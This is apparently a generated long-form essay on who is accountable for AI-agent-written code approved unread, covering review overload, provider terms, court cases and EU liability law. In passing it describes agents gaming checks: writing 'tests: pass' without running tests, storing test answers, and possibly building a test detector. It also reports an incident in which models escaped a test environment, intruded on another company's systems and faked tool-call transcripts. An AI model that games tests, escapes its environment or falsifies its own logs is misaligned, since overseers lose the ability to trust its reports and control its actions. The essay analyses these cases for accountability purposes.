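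## Who is responsible for code approved without understanding

Suppose the shop's owner asks for a page where customers can track a refund. A coding agent builds one that takes an order number from the web address and displays that order, along with the customer's name, home address and phone number. The page doesn't check whether the visitor placed the order. An engineer sees that the tests pass and approves the change without reading it. Seven months later, a stranger notices that changing the last digit of the number brings up another customer's order. He copies the details of 40,000 customers, some of whom last bought something nine years ago.

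The engineer's name is on the approval, so people will probably question her first. It is less clear what she could tell them, or whether she deserves the blame.

### Bovens's definition of accountability

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability more narrowly than the general sense of good conduct in which people often use the word. In his definition, an actor, which can be a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a manager, a journalist, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and they don't have to follow every time. But if consequences were impossible, Bovens thinks, the actor would only be supplying information.

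The engineer can explain to the owner that she approved the code because she had a long queue and the tests passed. The owner can judge her conduct and discipline her. But if he asks why the page showed addresses to strangers, she can't tell him, because she never knew how the code worked. A new session of the agent could read the code and explain it well, but an agent has no job or reputation to lose. Under Bovens's definition, one party must be able to both give the explanation and face the consequences.

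The shop could publish the code and the full record of the agent's session. Bovens would call that transparency, which helps a forum but doesn't replace one, because nobody in particular has to examine what the shop published. Compensation isn't enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people who think only about liability, especially who must pay for a harm, overlook other parts of responsibility. An insurer could compensate all 40,000 customers without anyone explaining how the page came to be that way.

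### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that accountability was eroding as societies came to depend on computers. She identified four barriers to accountability, all of which appear in the shop's case.

When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. This is known as the problem of many hands.

| Who | Contribution | Possible defence |
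| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Asked for the page without mentioning logins | Any competent programmer would have added one |
| Engineer | Approved the change unread | The tests passed and she had no time |
| Head of engineering | Set the pace of approvals | Every change had a named approver |
| Agent's provider | Supplied a model that left out the check | Its terms told users to check the output |

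Each defence is partly true, and each shifts the blame to someone else. Coding agents reduce the number of people involved, since one engineer with an agent may do the work of several programmers. That could make it easier to tell who is responsible. But the company could have questioned those programmers about their decisions and disciplined them, and it can't discipline an agent.

Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable. All large programs have bugs, but someone could have avoided this one, since an ordinary test with two customer accounts would have revealed it. People may make this excuse even more readily for AI-written code, because they expect models to make mistakes.

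People also blame the computer. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *(No) Separation of Concerns* that a phrase such as "the agent decided" names no accountable person. They recommend that incident reports name the agent's configuration and the person who approved the change.

Nissenbaum's remaining barrier to accountability is ownership without liability. Companies own software and profit from it, but their contracts disclaim responsibility for what it does. Contracts for AI coding tools do the same.

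### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) summarises Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that some machines create a responsibility gap. He argued that the operators of these machines can't fully predict what the machines will do, so nobody meets the usual conditions for being held responsible, and the machine can't bear responsibility either.

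The engineer could have predicted that agents sometimes leave out things like login checks, even if she could not have predicted that this agent would leave out this one. The finished code was also available to her before it did any harm, whereas an operator whose machine does something unexpected while running has no chance to review it first. If she had enough time to read the code, her ignorance was avoidable and there is no gap in responsibility.

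Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having little control over the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The engineer would be in a moral crumple zone if she had a few minutes for each change, couldn't slow the queue, and lost her job over the exposed data while the shop kept the same targets. The blame would be fair if she had an hour for each change and spent it on something else.

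Both problems can occur in one case, because an organisation that can't find anyone who was properly in control may hold responsible the person whose name is in the record. Farrag and Saber see a risk of this in the tools they studied. For example, according to GitHub's documentation, commits list the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, while GitHub's terms make the user responsible.

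### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, explain how an organisation can reach this point even though everyone follows the rules. They separate authority from capacity. Someone has authority over a decision if the organisation recognizes that person's right to make it. Someone has capacity for it if, in the time available, they can work out what the change does, on what basis, and how it could plausibly fail. For a decision D, they define

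responsibility vacuum(D) ⇔ D occurred, and nobody had both authority over D and capacity for D.

The definition covers only decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong. The decision about the refund page qualifies because the shop can't retrieve 40,000 addresses by taking the page down.

The vacuum depends on two rates. G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, and H is the number that a person can properly verify in that time. Suppose agents produce 150 changes in an eight-hour day and one engineer has to approve them all, which gives her 480/150 = 3.2 minutes for each. If a typical change takes 20 minutes to understand, H is 24 a day and G is more than six times as large. She still has the authority to approve every change, but she doesn't have time to understand most of them. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review, because her approval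 no longer depends on whether she understands the change.

After a failure, the engineer says she relied on the automatic checks, but those checks may have depended on the agent's own report. Romanchuk and Bondar give a schematic example in which a program accepts an agent's work if the report contains the text "tests: pass", which an agent can write without running a test. Every part of the process worked as its designers intended, but no one both authorised the refund page and understood it.

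They claim that once G is far enough above H, understanding stops playing any part in approvals, rather than declining gradually. This seems too strong. The engineer could spend half her day on the 12 riskiest changes, at 20 minutes each, and have about 1.7 minutes for each of the other 138. She would understand those 12, and the refund page might be among them because it displays customers' addresses. A vacuum would remain for the rest, although many might be harmless or easy to reverse.

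The argument also depends on each change needing its own approval and on the organisation favouring speed over careful checking. The shop could hire six more engineers, but it would lose much of what it hoped to save and would have to hire again whenever the agents got faster.

### Whether more automated checks make it worse

After a failure, a team usually adds automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that this widens the vacuum once reviewers are at their limit. An engineer with no time to spare will look at a row of green check marks, which takes a second to read, instead of a diff, which takes minutes. The more marks there are, the more complete they look. Over time the team comes to expect such reviews, its members become less familiar with the code, and H falls.

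They argue for this without measuring it, and say the vacuum follows from their assumptions and needs no empirical validation. It does follow from them, but whether an extra check makes people read less is a question about behavior. Research on people's excessive trust in automation makes the effect plausible, but its size could be anything from trivial to severe. An experiment could give engineers the same changes with either five or fifty passing checks, then record how long they spend on the code and how well they can explain it.

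The claim is also about understanding, not the number of faults. A check that tries to open one customer's order from another customer's account would have stopped the refund page, regardless of what the engineer understood. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that such checks work. A team could therefore understand less and still have fewer exposures, and its customers might prefer that.

Some automation may increase capacity. If a tool takes over the parts of a review that need no judgment and cuts the time per change from 20 minutes to 15, H rises from 24 to 32 a day. A tool could also report that a change makes names, addresses and phone numbers visible without a login. The engineer could grasp that in seconds, and she would learn much more about the change than she would from a green mark. So a check's effect on human responsibility probably depends on whether it helps the reviewer understand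 the change or only gives her permission to proceed.

### What the terms of service require

Companies that provide coding agents have settled part of the question by contract. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Providers usually give users any rights the provider has in the output, and make users responsible for whether it is correct and legal. Under OpenAI's terms, for example, users own the output and must evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's consumer terms cap the company's total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Replit and Cursor also require users to cover certain losses or legal claims that result from their use of the service.

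Treude finds this reasonable for a tool that suggests code to someone watching closely. It is harder to defend for an agent that plans and carries out many steps alone, but under the terms, whatever the agent does counts as the user's own act. He proposes recording who is responsible at each stage: who started the task, who approved the plan, who made the change, and who merged or deployed it. For the refund page, this record would distinguish the owner's request from the engineer's approval.

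The terms allocate responsibility only between the provider and the user. They don't determine what either owes the 40,000 customers, who never agreed to them. A contract may also lack an express duty to check output, even where one would expect it. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate output, but found no such duty in the three volume-licensing documents they searched. Customers with volume licences may still have a duty under general law.

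Companies that build software with agents can pass the risk on to their customers. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* discusses this in relation to StrongDM, which forbids human review of its agents' code. Software companies have used contracts to disclaim almost all responsibility for decades, and they now use nearly identical wording for products whose code nobody has looked at. If customers asked how StrongDM made its product, the company could truthfully say that agents wrote it and other agents tested it until the scores were high enough. That wouldn't help customers much, because there is no standard for what score is high enough.

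The commentary suggests that a confident company could offer a warranty based on its test scores and how many situations its tests cover. It reports that no company has done so, partly because insurers cannot price the risk. Its claim that no person wrote the tests is overstated, since it also describes StrongDM's staff as designing the test scenarios. If the software let strangers open other people's files, those staff could at least explain why no scenario had covered that.

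### What an approval records

The terms tell users to check an agent's work, but an approval doesn't show that anyone checked it. Farrag and Saber examined the published documentation of four coding tools (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They followed a change through nine stages, from assigning the task to deploying the code, and noted what each document said about who may act, who must check, and what record remains.

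Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions. But Cursor also offers a product that assesses the risk of each pull request and can approve those below a threshold the user sets once. Farrag and Saber note that, on the ordinary reading of such a contract, the user keeps this duty even when delegating the checking, so the terms and the product don't contradict each other. However, nobody can tell from the approval whether a person evaluated the change. GitHub's audit log has a field for marking AI agents, but Farrag and Saber found no page stating that it would mark the account under which Cursor's approver may run.

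GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a similar feature on 1 September. If an administrator turns it on, Copilot's approval counts toward the approvals a project requires. Administrators can limit it to certain files, so the shop could let Copilot approve changes to the product page but not to anything that handles customers' details. In March, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) had announced a way to skip another human step. Until then, a project's automatic scripts, which may have access to passwords, ran on the agent's changes only after a person clicked a button, which they could do without reading the code.

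Farrag and Saber found no record, at any stage for any of the four tools, that would show the user had carried out the check the terms require. This finding needs some caution because it concerns documentation rather than practice, and because other readers tested eight of the study's claims that something was missing and refuted five. The central claim held up in two close readings but didn't go through the same test.

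They also report that the audit log shows that a review was submitted, but not whether it was an approval or only a comment, and that the log goes back only 180 days. They conclude that seven months after a merge, the published record can't show who endorsed a change. This seems too strong, because the pull request normally still shows who approved it. The shop could therefore find out which engineer approved the change, but not whether she had read the code.

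It may be impossible to record whether someone has really read a diff. Reading leaves no trace, and a reviewer required to tick a box marked "I have read this" might do so by reflex. The company could at least let her choose between "I read this and can explain it" and "I am releasing this because the checks passed". She would then have an honest option, and the company would know how much of its code had been released unread.

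For *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2026), Dorner, Thode and colleagues asked 100 developers at five companies what they expected from code review over the next five years. Only 23% expected to spend less time on it. Several expected people to remain responsible while AI did more of the reviewing, and one predicted that people would have to review both the code and the AI's review of it. Dorner and colleagues point out that evaluation is moving to tools that can't bear responsibility.

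### The Linux kernel's sign-off rule

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, hold individual people responsible for contributed code. Every contribution needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents must not add this line, because only people can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-written code and take full responsibility for it.

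The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers, who decide what enters the kernel, may reject the code without a detailed review. Contributors should also disclose which tools they used and, if a few prompts produced most of the code, include the prompts.

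Someone can sign without reading, just as the engineer approved the code. The rule has force because it comes with most of what Bovens requires. The contributor is the actor, and the maintainers are a forum that can ask questions and refuse the change. They also ask their questions before the code does any harm. A maintainer who received the refund page might have asked who was allowed to open it, and an engineer who hadn't read the code would have had to find out.

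The rule works by limiting G. Maintainers can refuse as much code as they like, but the shop's engineer may have no power to refuse 126 of the day's 150 changes. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the policy grew out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers, where Sasha Levin promised to write it down but didn't commit to enforcing it. The policy therefore depends on maintainers having enough time to ask questions, and the kernel's guidelines describe that time as scarce.

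### Responsibility for choosing not to read

People who favor ending the practice of reading code can reply that there is no responsibility vacuum, because whoever decided to deploy unread code is responsible for that decision. In the shop, this may be the head of engineering, who gave one engineer 150 changes a day and treated passing tests as sufficient. She could understand that policy without understanding the refund page. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition can similarly link a failure to an earlier choice.

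This is a good answer to Matthias, because a risk can be predictable even when no single fault is. Suppose one change in 10,000 exposes customer data. At 150 changes a day over 250 working days, the shop makes 37,500 changes a year and should expect almost four exposures. The chance of at least one is about 98%. The head of engineering can't call an exposure unforeseeable if she knew these figures or could have obtained them. The Stanford commentary applies an even stricter principle, requiring "zero gap between AI system behavior and deployer's liability".

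The reply is weaker if she had no good way to estimate the risk. Perhaps the provider exaggerated the agent's reliability, or the tests never checked whether one customer could open another's order. Then some of the responsibility belongs to the people who supplied the misleading evidence, although she still chose to rely on it. The engineer also keeps some responsibility if she knew her approvals meant nothing and could have said so.

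Taking responsibility for a policy also doesn't explain a failure. The head of engineering can justify the policy by saying that reading every change would have cost more than the expected harm. The customers may accept that and still want to know why a refund page displayed their phone numbers.

### Ethical choices in an agent's defaults

Some of the harm came from choices that nobody in the shop knew about. The refund page needed to show only the order number and the refund's status, but the agent made it show the customer's name, address and phone number too. The page covered every order the shop had ever taken, so it exposed the details of customers from as long as nine years ago.

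Cheong and colleagues argue that many of an agent's technical choices are also ethical ones. An agent that adds a feature decides how long the program keeps personal data, whether that data goes into the logs, and whether blind people can use the new page with a screen reader. If the agent picks defaults and a developer approves them, perhaps nobody has made these choices deliberately. The diff shows only code, so the ethical side of a choice is easy to miss. Psychologists call this ethical fading, a term Tenbrunsel and Messick introduced in 2004 for failing to notice the moral aspects of one's own decisions.

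Reading the code doesn't fully solve the problem. An engineer who is checking whether the page works may see the word `address` without questioning it. Human programmers also choose such defaults without much thought, but a colleague can ask them why, and they may learn to raise the question next time.

Cheong and colleagues suggest that a team list the kinds of choices an agent must refer to a person, such as those that affect who can see personal data. The agent should also state in each pull request every choice that its instructions left open. A second person should review any change that involves a kind of choice on the team's list. The team should keep agents' pull requests small enough for one person to read.

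These suggestions come from a review of 33 philosophical papers about AI agents in general, and Cheong and colleagues have not tested them with software teams. An agent can only list the choices it notices, and a complete list might be too long to read. The line "displays name, address and phone number for all orders since the shop opened" would still have been worth including. The owner could have understood it without reading any code, and he is the one who should decide how much of his customers' data to show.

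### Owners for whole systems

Romanchuk and Bondar think organisations have only three ways to deal with the responsibility vacuum, each with a drawback. They can slow their agents down enough for people to keep up. They can make someone responsible for a batch of changes or a whole system, instead of for each change. Or they can let the system deploy its own code and treat the results as the organisation's liability.

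Bovens allows an organisation to be the actor, so an organisation that chose the last option could still be held accountable. The shop, as a company, might have to explain the exposed data and face the consequences. But someone would have to give that explanation on its behalf and know enough to answer questions.

Suppose the shop puts one person in charge of everything that handles customers' details. She couldn't understand 150 changes a day either. She would instead set the conditions under which changes go out: which data the agents can reach, which pages require a login, how long the shop keeps addresses, and which changes a person must read. She could understand and defend those decisions. She might also have someone try each week to open another customer's order, and stop all releases if it worked. If she had limited the refund page to recent orders, fewer customers would have lost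 their privacy, even if the agent had still left out the login check.

Romanchuk and Bondar compare their problem to automated trading, where computers buy and sell faster than anyone can supervise. After failures there, regulators introduced controls on the whole system, such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. These limit the damage without anyone judging each trade. But a sharp fall in prices is easy to detect, whereas the refund page leaked data while appearing to work normally. A system owner would need to look for such failures before anyone complained.

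She would also need the power to delay a release, money for checks, and reliable information about what the agents are doing. Without these, she would be in the same position as the engineer, taking the blame for a larger system that she barely controlled.

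## Explaining failures afterwards: evidence, courts and liability law

After a stranger has copied the details of 40,000 customers through the shop's refund page, the shop has to find out why this was possible, and the customers may have to prove it in court. Experts examined programs for such purposes long before coding agents existed. Sometimes they found most of what they needed in the source code, and in one famous case they managed without it.

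### Toyota's throttle software

In 2007 a Toyota Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger. At the trial in October 2013, the plaintiffs blamed the electronic throttle control, which regulates engine power. According to Koopman (2014), an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, Toyota's lawyer suggested that Bookout had pumped the accelerator instead of the brake and realised her mistake too late.

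Several hundred lawsuits made similar claims about Toyota's cars, but this was the first in which a jury heard extensive expert testimony about the source code, according to Yoshida's *Toyota Case* (2013). In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr describes leading a team of seven engineers who began reviewing that code in January 2012, 21 months before the trial. He concluded that the code was of unreasonable quality and contained bugs, including some that could cause unintended acceleration, according to EDN's *Toyotas killer firmware*. The jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

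A safety researcher at the University of York asked on a mailing list, in *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, whether it was fair to say that the experts had found plausible ways for the software to cause such an accident but no evidence linking them to this one. Source code can show what a program might do, but investigators usually need a record from the day in question, such as a log, to learn what it did. A civil jury can decide on the balance of probabilities and doesn't have to give reasons, so nobody can tell how much the evidence about the code influenced the verdict.

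Barr's team also used the code as evidence of how carefully Toyota had worked. This is harder with code from an agent, because a tangled program may reflect how the model writes code more than how carefully the company worked. A lawyer trying to show carelessness would do better to ask how the company checked the program before releasing it.

### The code behind a DNA match

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey's Appellate Division decided whether a man accused of murder could see the source code of a program that linked him to the crime. Police had found a revolver and a ski mask along his escape route. Some of the DNA samples from these items were too small or too mixed for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to the company Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, estimates how much more probable the data would be if the sample contained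 the suspect's DNA than if it contained an unrelated person's instead.

Mark Perlin, who co-founded the company and wrote the code, testified that the defence didn't need to see it. He pointed to more than thirty validation studies. He also estimated that a person could read about ten of the program's 170,000 lines an hour. At that rate, reading all of it would take 17,000 hours, or eight and a half working years.

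The company offered to let the defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, inspect the code under its own conditions. He would read it under supervision, take notes only by hand, and face an automatic penalty of $1 million if he broke the agreement. Adams objected that he also needed to compile and run the code to inspect it rigorously.

The court sided with the defence. It ruled that a defendant who shows a particular need for the code may have it under a protective order, which keeps it from competitors. The order also had to cover the records of the program's development, including its requirements, design, tests, bug reports and change logs. Two computer scientists who advised the court had called such documents a road map to the code. They partly answer Perlin's estimate of eight and a half years, because an expert can start with the parts of the code where bugs have been found before.

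The judges relied on the findings of earlier reviews. In one, Adams had found that the code of FST, a similar program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions, didn't carry out the method described in its validation studies. The judges also mentioned coding errors in a competing program, STRmix. STRmix (2021) replied that some of the briefs before the court contained incorrect information about its software. New Jersey's attorney general had argued that validation studies, Perlin's testimony and rulings elsewhere were enough. But according to Upturn, an advocacy group that submitted a brief, the version of TrueAllele in this case was newer than all of those studies.

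That problem would be far worse for a program that agents change 150 times a day. A test report from March may describe a very different program from the one that ran in April. However, the ruling concerns what a criminal defendant needs to challenge novel scientific evidence, not compensation for harm, so it doesn't give the shop's customers a right to its code.

### Volkswagen's test detector

Regulators test a car's emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory at a published schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using a "defeat device", software that recognised this test. Outside the test, some of the affected cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

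Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out how the software did this. They didn't have its source code. They had the firmware, the machine code stored in the car's engine controller, which the controller's manufacturer, Bosch, had developed. When the engine started at ordinary temperatures and air pressure, the software assumed that a test might be under way. It then measured the time t since the car had first gone above a set speed and the distance d it had travelled. For each known test i, the firmware contained a lower limit Lᵢ and an upper limit Uᵢ, and it checked whether

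Lᵢ(t) ≤ d ≤ Uᵢ(t).

After the car had gone outside the limits of each test at least once, the software treated the drive as real-world driving and switched to a mode with weaker emission controls. From 2009, some versions also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees, which is unnecessary when a car is tested on rollers.

Investigators may still need readable text. Contag and colleagues had Bosch's diagrams of what each part of the software did, and files that named its variables. Both had leaked to hobbyists who modify car engines. With this help, the researchers built a program that searched 926 versions of the firmware and found a possible defeat device in 406.

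The documents also show that a readable name can mislead. Bosch's diagrams called the test detector an "acoustic condition", as if it concerned engine noise. Someone skimming the source code might have read that label and moved on. The limits were more revealing because several closely followed official test schedules, which is hard to explain unless somebody wanted the software to recognise those tests.

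This is good evidence of a purpose, but not of who shared it. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created the device and that Volkswagen enabled it by choosing the settings. Establishing what particular managers knew would require emails, minutes and witnesses.

### When the author was an agent

Perlin could testify for two days about a program he had written. If an AI agent wrote the program, a court could question the person who gave the instructions and the person who approved the result, but perhaps neither would know why the code was written that way.

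It may also be harder to tell whether anyone intended the harm. A carmaker might ask an agent for the most powerful engine software that passes the emissions test. The agent could write a test detector by itself, much as the agent in SpecBench stored the answers to its visible tests instead of writing a compiler. The code would then look like Volkswagen's, although no person had planned to cheat. To tell the two cases apart, a court would have to find out what the carmaker had asked for and whether anyone had noticed the result.

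Kainan and Hershman propose keeping the records that such an inquiry would need. In their design, software outside the agent's reach saves each session as it happens: the prompts, the model's written reasoning, each tool use and its result, the agent's replies, and the exact version of the model. When someone commits the finished change, the system creates a signed statement that names the commit, an accountable owner and any human reviewers. It also contains a digital fingerprint of each session log, so anyone can tell whether the log has changed since.

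For the refund page, these records could answer some of the customers' questions:

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | Whether the owner mentioned logins | What the owner took for granted |
| Plan and written reasoning | Whether the agent considered who could open the page | Whether this text gives the real cause of its choice |
| Tool calls | Which files the agent read and changed | Anything it did outside the recording |
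| Test results | Which situations the tests covered | How the page behaves in other situations |
| Approval | Who accepted the change, and when | Whether she had read or understood it |

A signature shows only that a particular signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that it doesn't show the record is complete or true. If the recording software misses a session, no log of it exists, and someone can still delete the logs that a signed statement refers to.

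Agents can also falsify their own transcripts. Kainan and Hershman cite an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is a strong reason to record tool calls where they run instead of relying on the agent's account. Kainan and Hershman describe the components of such a system but don't report on one in operation.

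In some ways a good log is better evidence than a witness. It records thousands of small steps as they happen. An engineer who approved the refund page seven months ago has probably forgotten the details and has a reason to remember them in her own favour. But a lawyer can ask her a question that nobody thought of earlier. If the log has no record of logins, a new session of the agent can only read the log and suggest an explanation, as an outside expert would.

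Investigators could also give the same model the same files and prompt a hundred times and count how often it leaves out the login check, a test that is impossible with people. If the model left out the check in 30 of 100 attempts, the shop could hardly call the omission unforeseeable, although the test wouldn't explain why it happened this time. Investigators could run the test only while the provider still offered that version of the model.

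### Proving that a rule was followed

Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues, who are computer scientists and lawyers, argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. They focused on automated decisions about people, such as who gets a visa or a tax audit. Published code may not be the code that actually ran, and even experts often can't predict a program's behaviour by reading it. If the program makes random choices, as in a lottery, nobody can check a past result from the code alone. Disclosure can also do harm, for example by showing tax evaders how to avoid an audit.

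Their alternative lets people check that an organisation followed its own rule, even if the rule stays secret. Applied to the shop's refunds, it might work like this:

1. The shop fixes its refund program P and picks a secret random number r.
2. It publishes c = H(P, r), where H is a hash function. This turns any text into a short code, and finding a different text with the same code is practically impossible. Publishing c therefore commits the shop to P, like putting the program in a sealed envelope. The random number stops outsiders from guessing P by trying out likely rules.
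3. When the program refuses a refund, the shop supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the shop knows some P and r for which H(P, r) = c, and that P, given this customer's data, produces a refusal.

The customer then knows that the shop used a rule it had fixed in advance. A court or an auditor could open the envelope later. In the Pickett case, such a commitment could have settled whether the version of TrueAllele that analysed the samples was one researchers had tested.

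But the customer with the late coat would receive a valid proof that the shop had applied its rule of 30 days from the order. Volkswagen's cars could also have passed, because the same program, including the test detector, ran in the laboratory and on the road. Kroll and colleagues' methods can also prove that a program has other properties, but someone has to state those properties first. An organisation also has to build all this in before anything goes wrong, because it can't commit to a rule after the decision.

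### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's law on compensation for defective products is about to change. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), as corrected in May 2026, covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules. Each country must put the directive into national law, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December as the deadline.

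The European Union's directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Its preamble excludes "the mere source code of software", which counts as information, like the text of an e-book. This could matter for StrongDM's Attractor, which the company published only as a specification. The specification is presumably information too. A business that had an agent build the program from it would probably count as the manufacturer, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes those who make a product for their own use.

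Suppose the shop sells an electric blanket under its own brand. A coding agent wrote the program that controls the temperature, and nobody read the code. A blanket overheats and burns a customer's bedroom. The shop counts as the manufacturer because its name is on the product, even if another company made the blanket.

The customer has to prove that the blanket was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, whether or not an engineer read its code. The directive also prevents the shop from using its terms of sale to limit what it owes an injured person. Agent providers' terms, which make users responsible for checking the output, don't reduce her claim against the shop.

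The directive also makes it easier for her to prove her case:

1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a fire report.
2. The court orders the shop to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, and it can require the shop to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
3. If the shop fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the blanket was defective. It presumes the same if the blanket broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the fire.
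4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is so complex, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it.
5. The shop can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A blanket that catches fire on its lowest setting has obviously malfunctioned, so she might win without anyone reading the code. The presumption for complex cases matters more when the malfunction is subtle, such as a medical pump giving slightly too much of a drug to patients who were already ill.

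The 40,000 customers whose details leaked would get nothing under this directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of personal files. It doesn't cover privacy breaches or purely financial losses by themselves, so those customers would have to rely on data protection law, and the customer with the late coat on contract or consumer law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent, and that the directive doesn't cover lost money.

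The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. Members of the European Parliament are now debating a replacement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks to one of them, Brando Benifei, about the gaps, including how to divide responsibility among the companies that build and use an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission president's allies disagreed about such rules in October.

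It is also unclear how far the agent's provider would be liable for the blanket. The directive makes manufacturers of defective components liable, but the agent, which wrote the temperature program, isn't itself a component of the blanket. The customer could perhaps argue that the agent was a defective product in its own right, but courts have not yet decided whether that argument would succeed.

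### Cybersecurity and human oversight

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, which would include the blanket if it came with an app. Kainan and Hershman summarise its timetable. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they must also document their products' vulnerabilities and components, and deal with vulnerabilities for as long as they support the product. The documentation must include a software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a program's components.

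None of this requires a person to read the code. The list of parts would help if an agent had added an unsafe component that nobody in the shop knew about. But it wouldn't show which session added the component or why, and the act doesn't require manufacturers to keep session logs. The act can still affect a lawsuit, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect, and the product liability directive includes cybersecurity rules that bear on safety among those rules.

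The EU's AI Act seems more relevant, since it requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Whoever uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is close to the combination of authority and capacity that Romanchuk and Bondar found missing in overloaded reviewers.

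The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the change to 27 July. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 for AI in areas such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

Even then, the duty will mostly not apply to coding agents. It covers high-risk systems in operation and, as Kainan and Hershman note, doesn't automatically extend to a tool used to make another product. If an agent wrote an AI system for sorting job applications, the employer would need someone who could question and override the system's rejections. That person wouldn't have to read the system's code, and nobody would have to supervise the agent writing it. The duty wouldn't cover the shop's refund page,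 which isn't a high-risk AI system.

### Does unreadable code help a defendant?

Under the product liability directive, a company can be held liable even if nobody can follow its code well enough to prove that the code was at fault. Great technical complexity is one of the grounds on which a court can presume a defect, and the company then has to produce evidence against the presumption. It may have little evidence if it can't explain its own program. A court can also require evidence that is easy to understand, which is hard to provide if the only evidence is code that the company's engineers can't follow.

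The claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. Unreadable code can make this harder, because her expert can't point to a suspicious line as Barr did.

A manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so a company can't rely on never having looked. A company that argues no human could have understood its code would also have to show that tests and AI analysis couldn't have exposed the defect, which gets harder as those tools improve.

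A company could avoid disclosing damaging session logs by deleting them or never keeping any, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has. But the same logs might have shown that it tested the blanket thoroughly, and it may need them for years, since claims generally expire ten years after a product reaches the market. Even the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep operating logs for only six months.

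Unreadable code helps a defendant more when the claimant has to prove fault without such presumptions, as she often must for purely financial losses. She may know that the program charged her too much but be unable to show that anyone was careless. Her lawyer's best argument may be that releasing code nobody could explain was itself careless. The strength of that argument would depend on what else the company had done to check the program.

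A company that cheats and isn't yet under suspicion gains the most. Volkswagen's software for detecting emissions tests stayed hidden for years, partly because outsiders could see only machine code and the results of predictable tests.

An honest company with unread code may be in a better position than one whose engineers read everything but kept no evidence. If the shop had a machine-checked proof that its program always turns off the heat above 50 degrees, and records showing that the burnt blanket ran this program, it could answer the customer's main allegation directly. Her expert would then question the proof's assumptions, such as that the temperature sensor is accurate.

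## How much control people should keep

When a company decides whether a person should read a code change, no one yet knows whether the change will cause harm. The time spent reading could instead go into better tests or clearer instructions for the agent, so reading is worthwhile only if it is more useful than those.

### When reading pays for itself

A simple rule is to read a change if

p × d × L > C.

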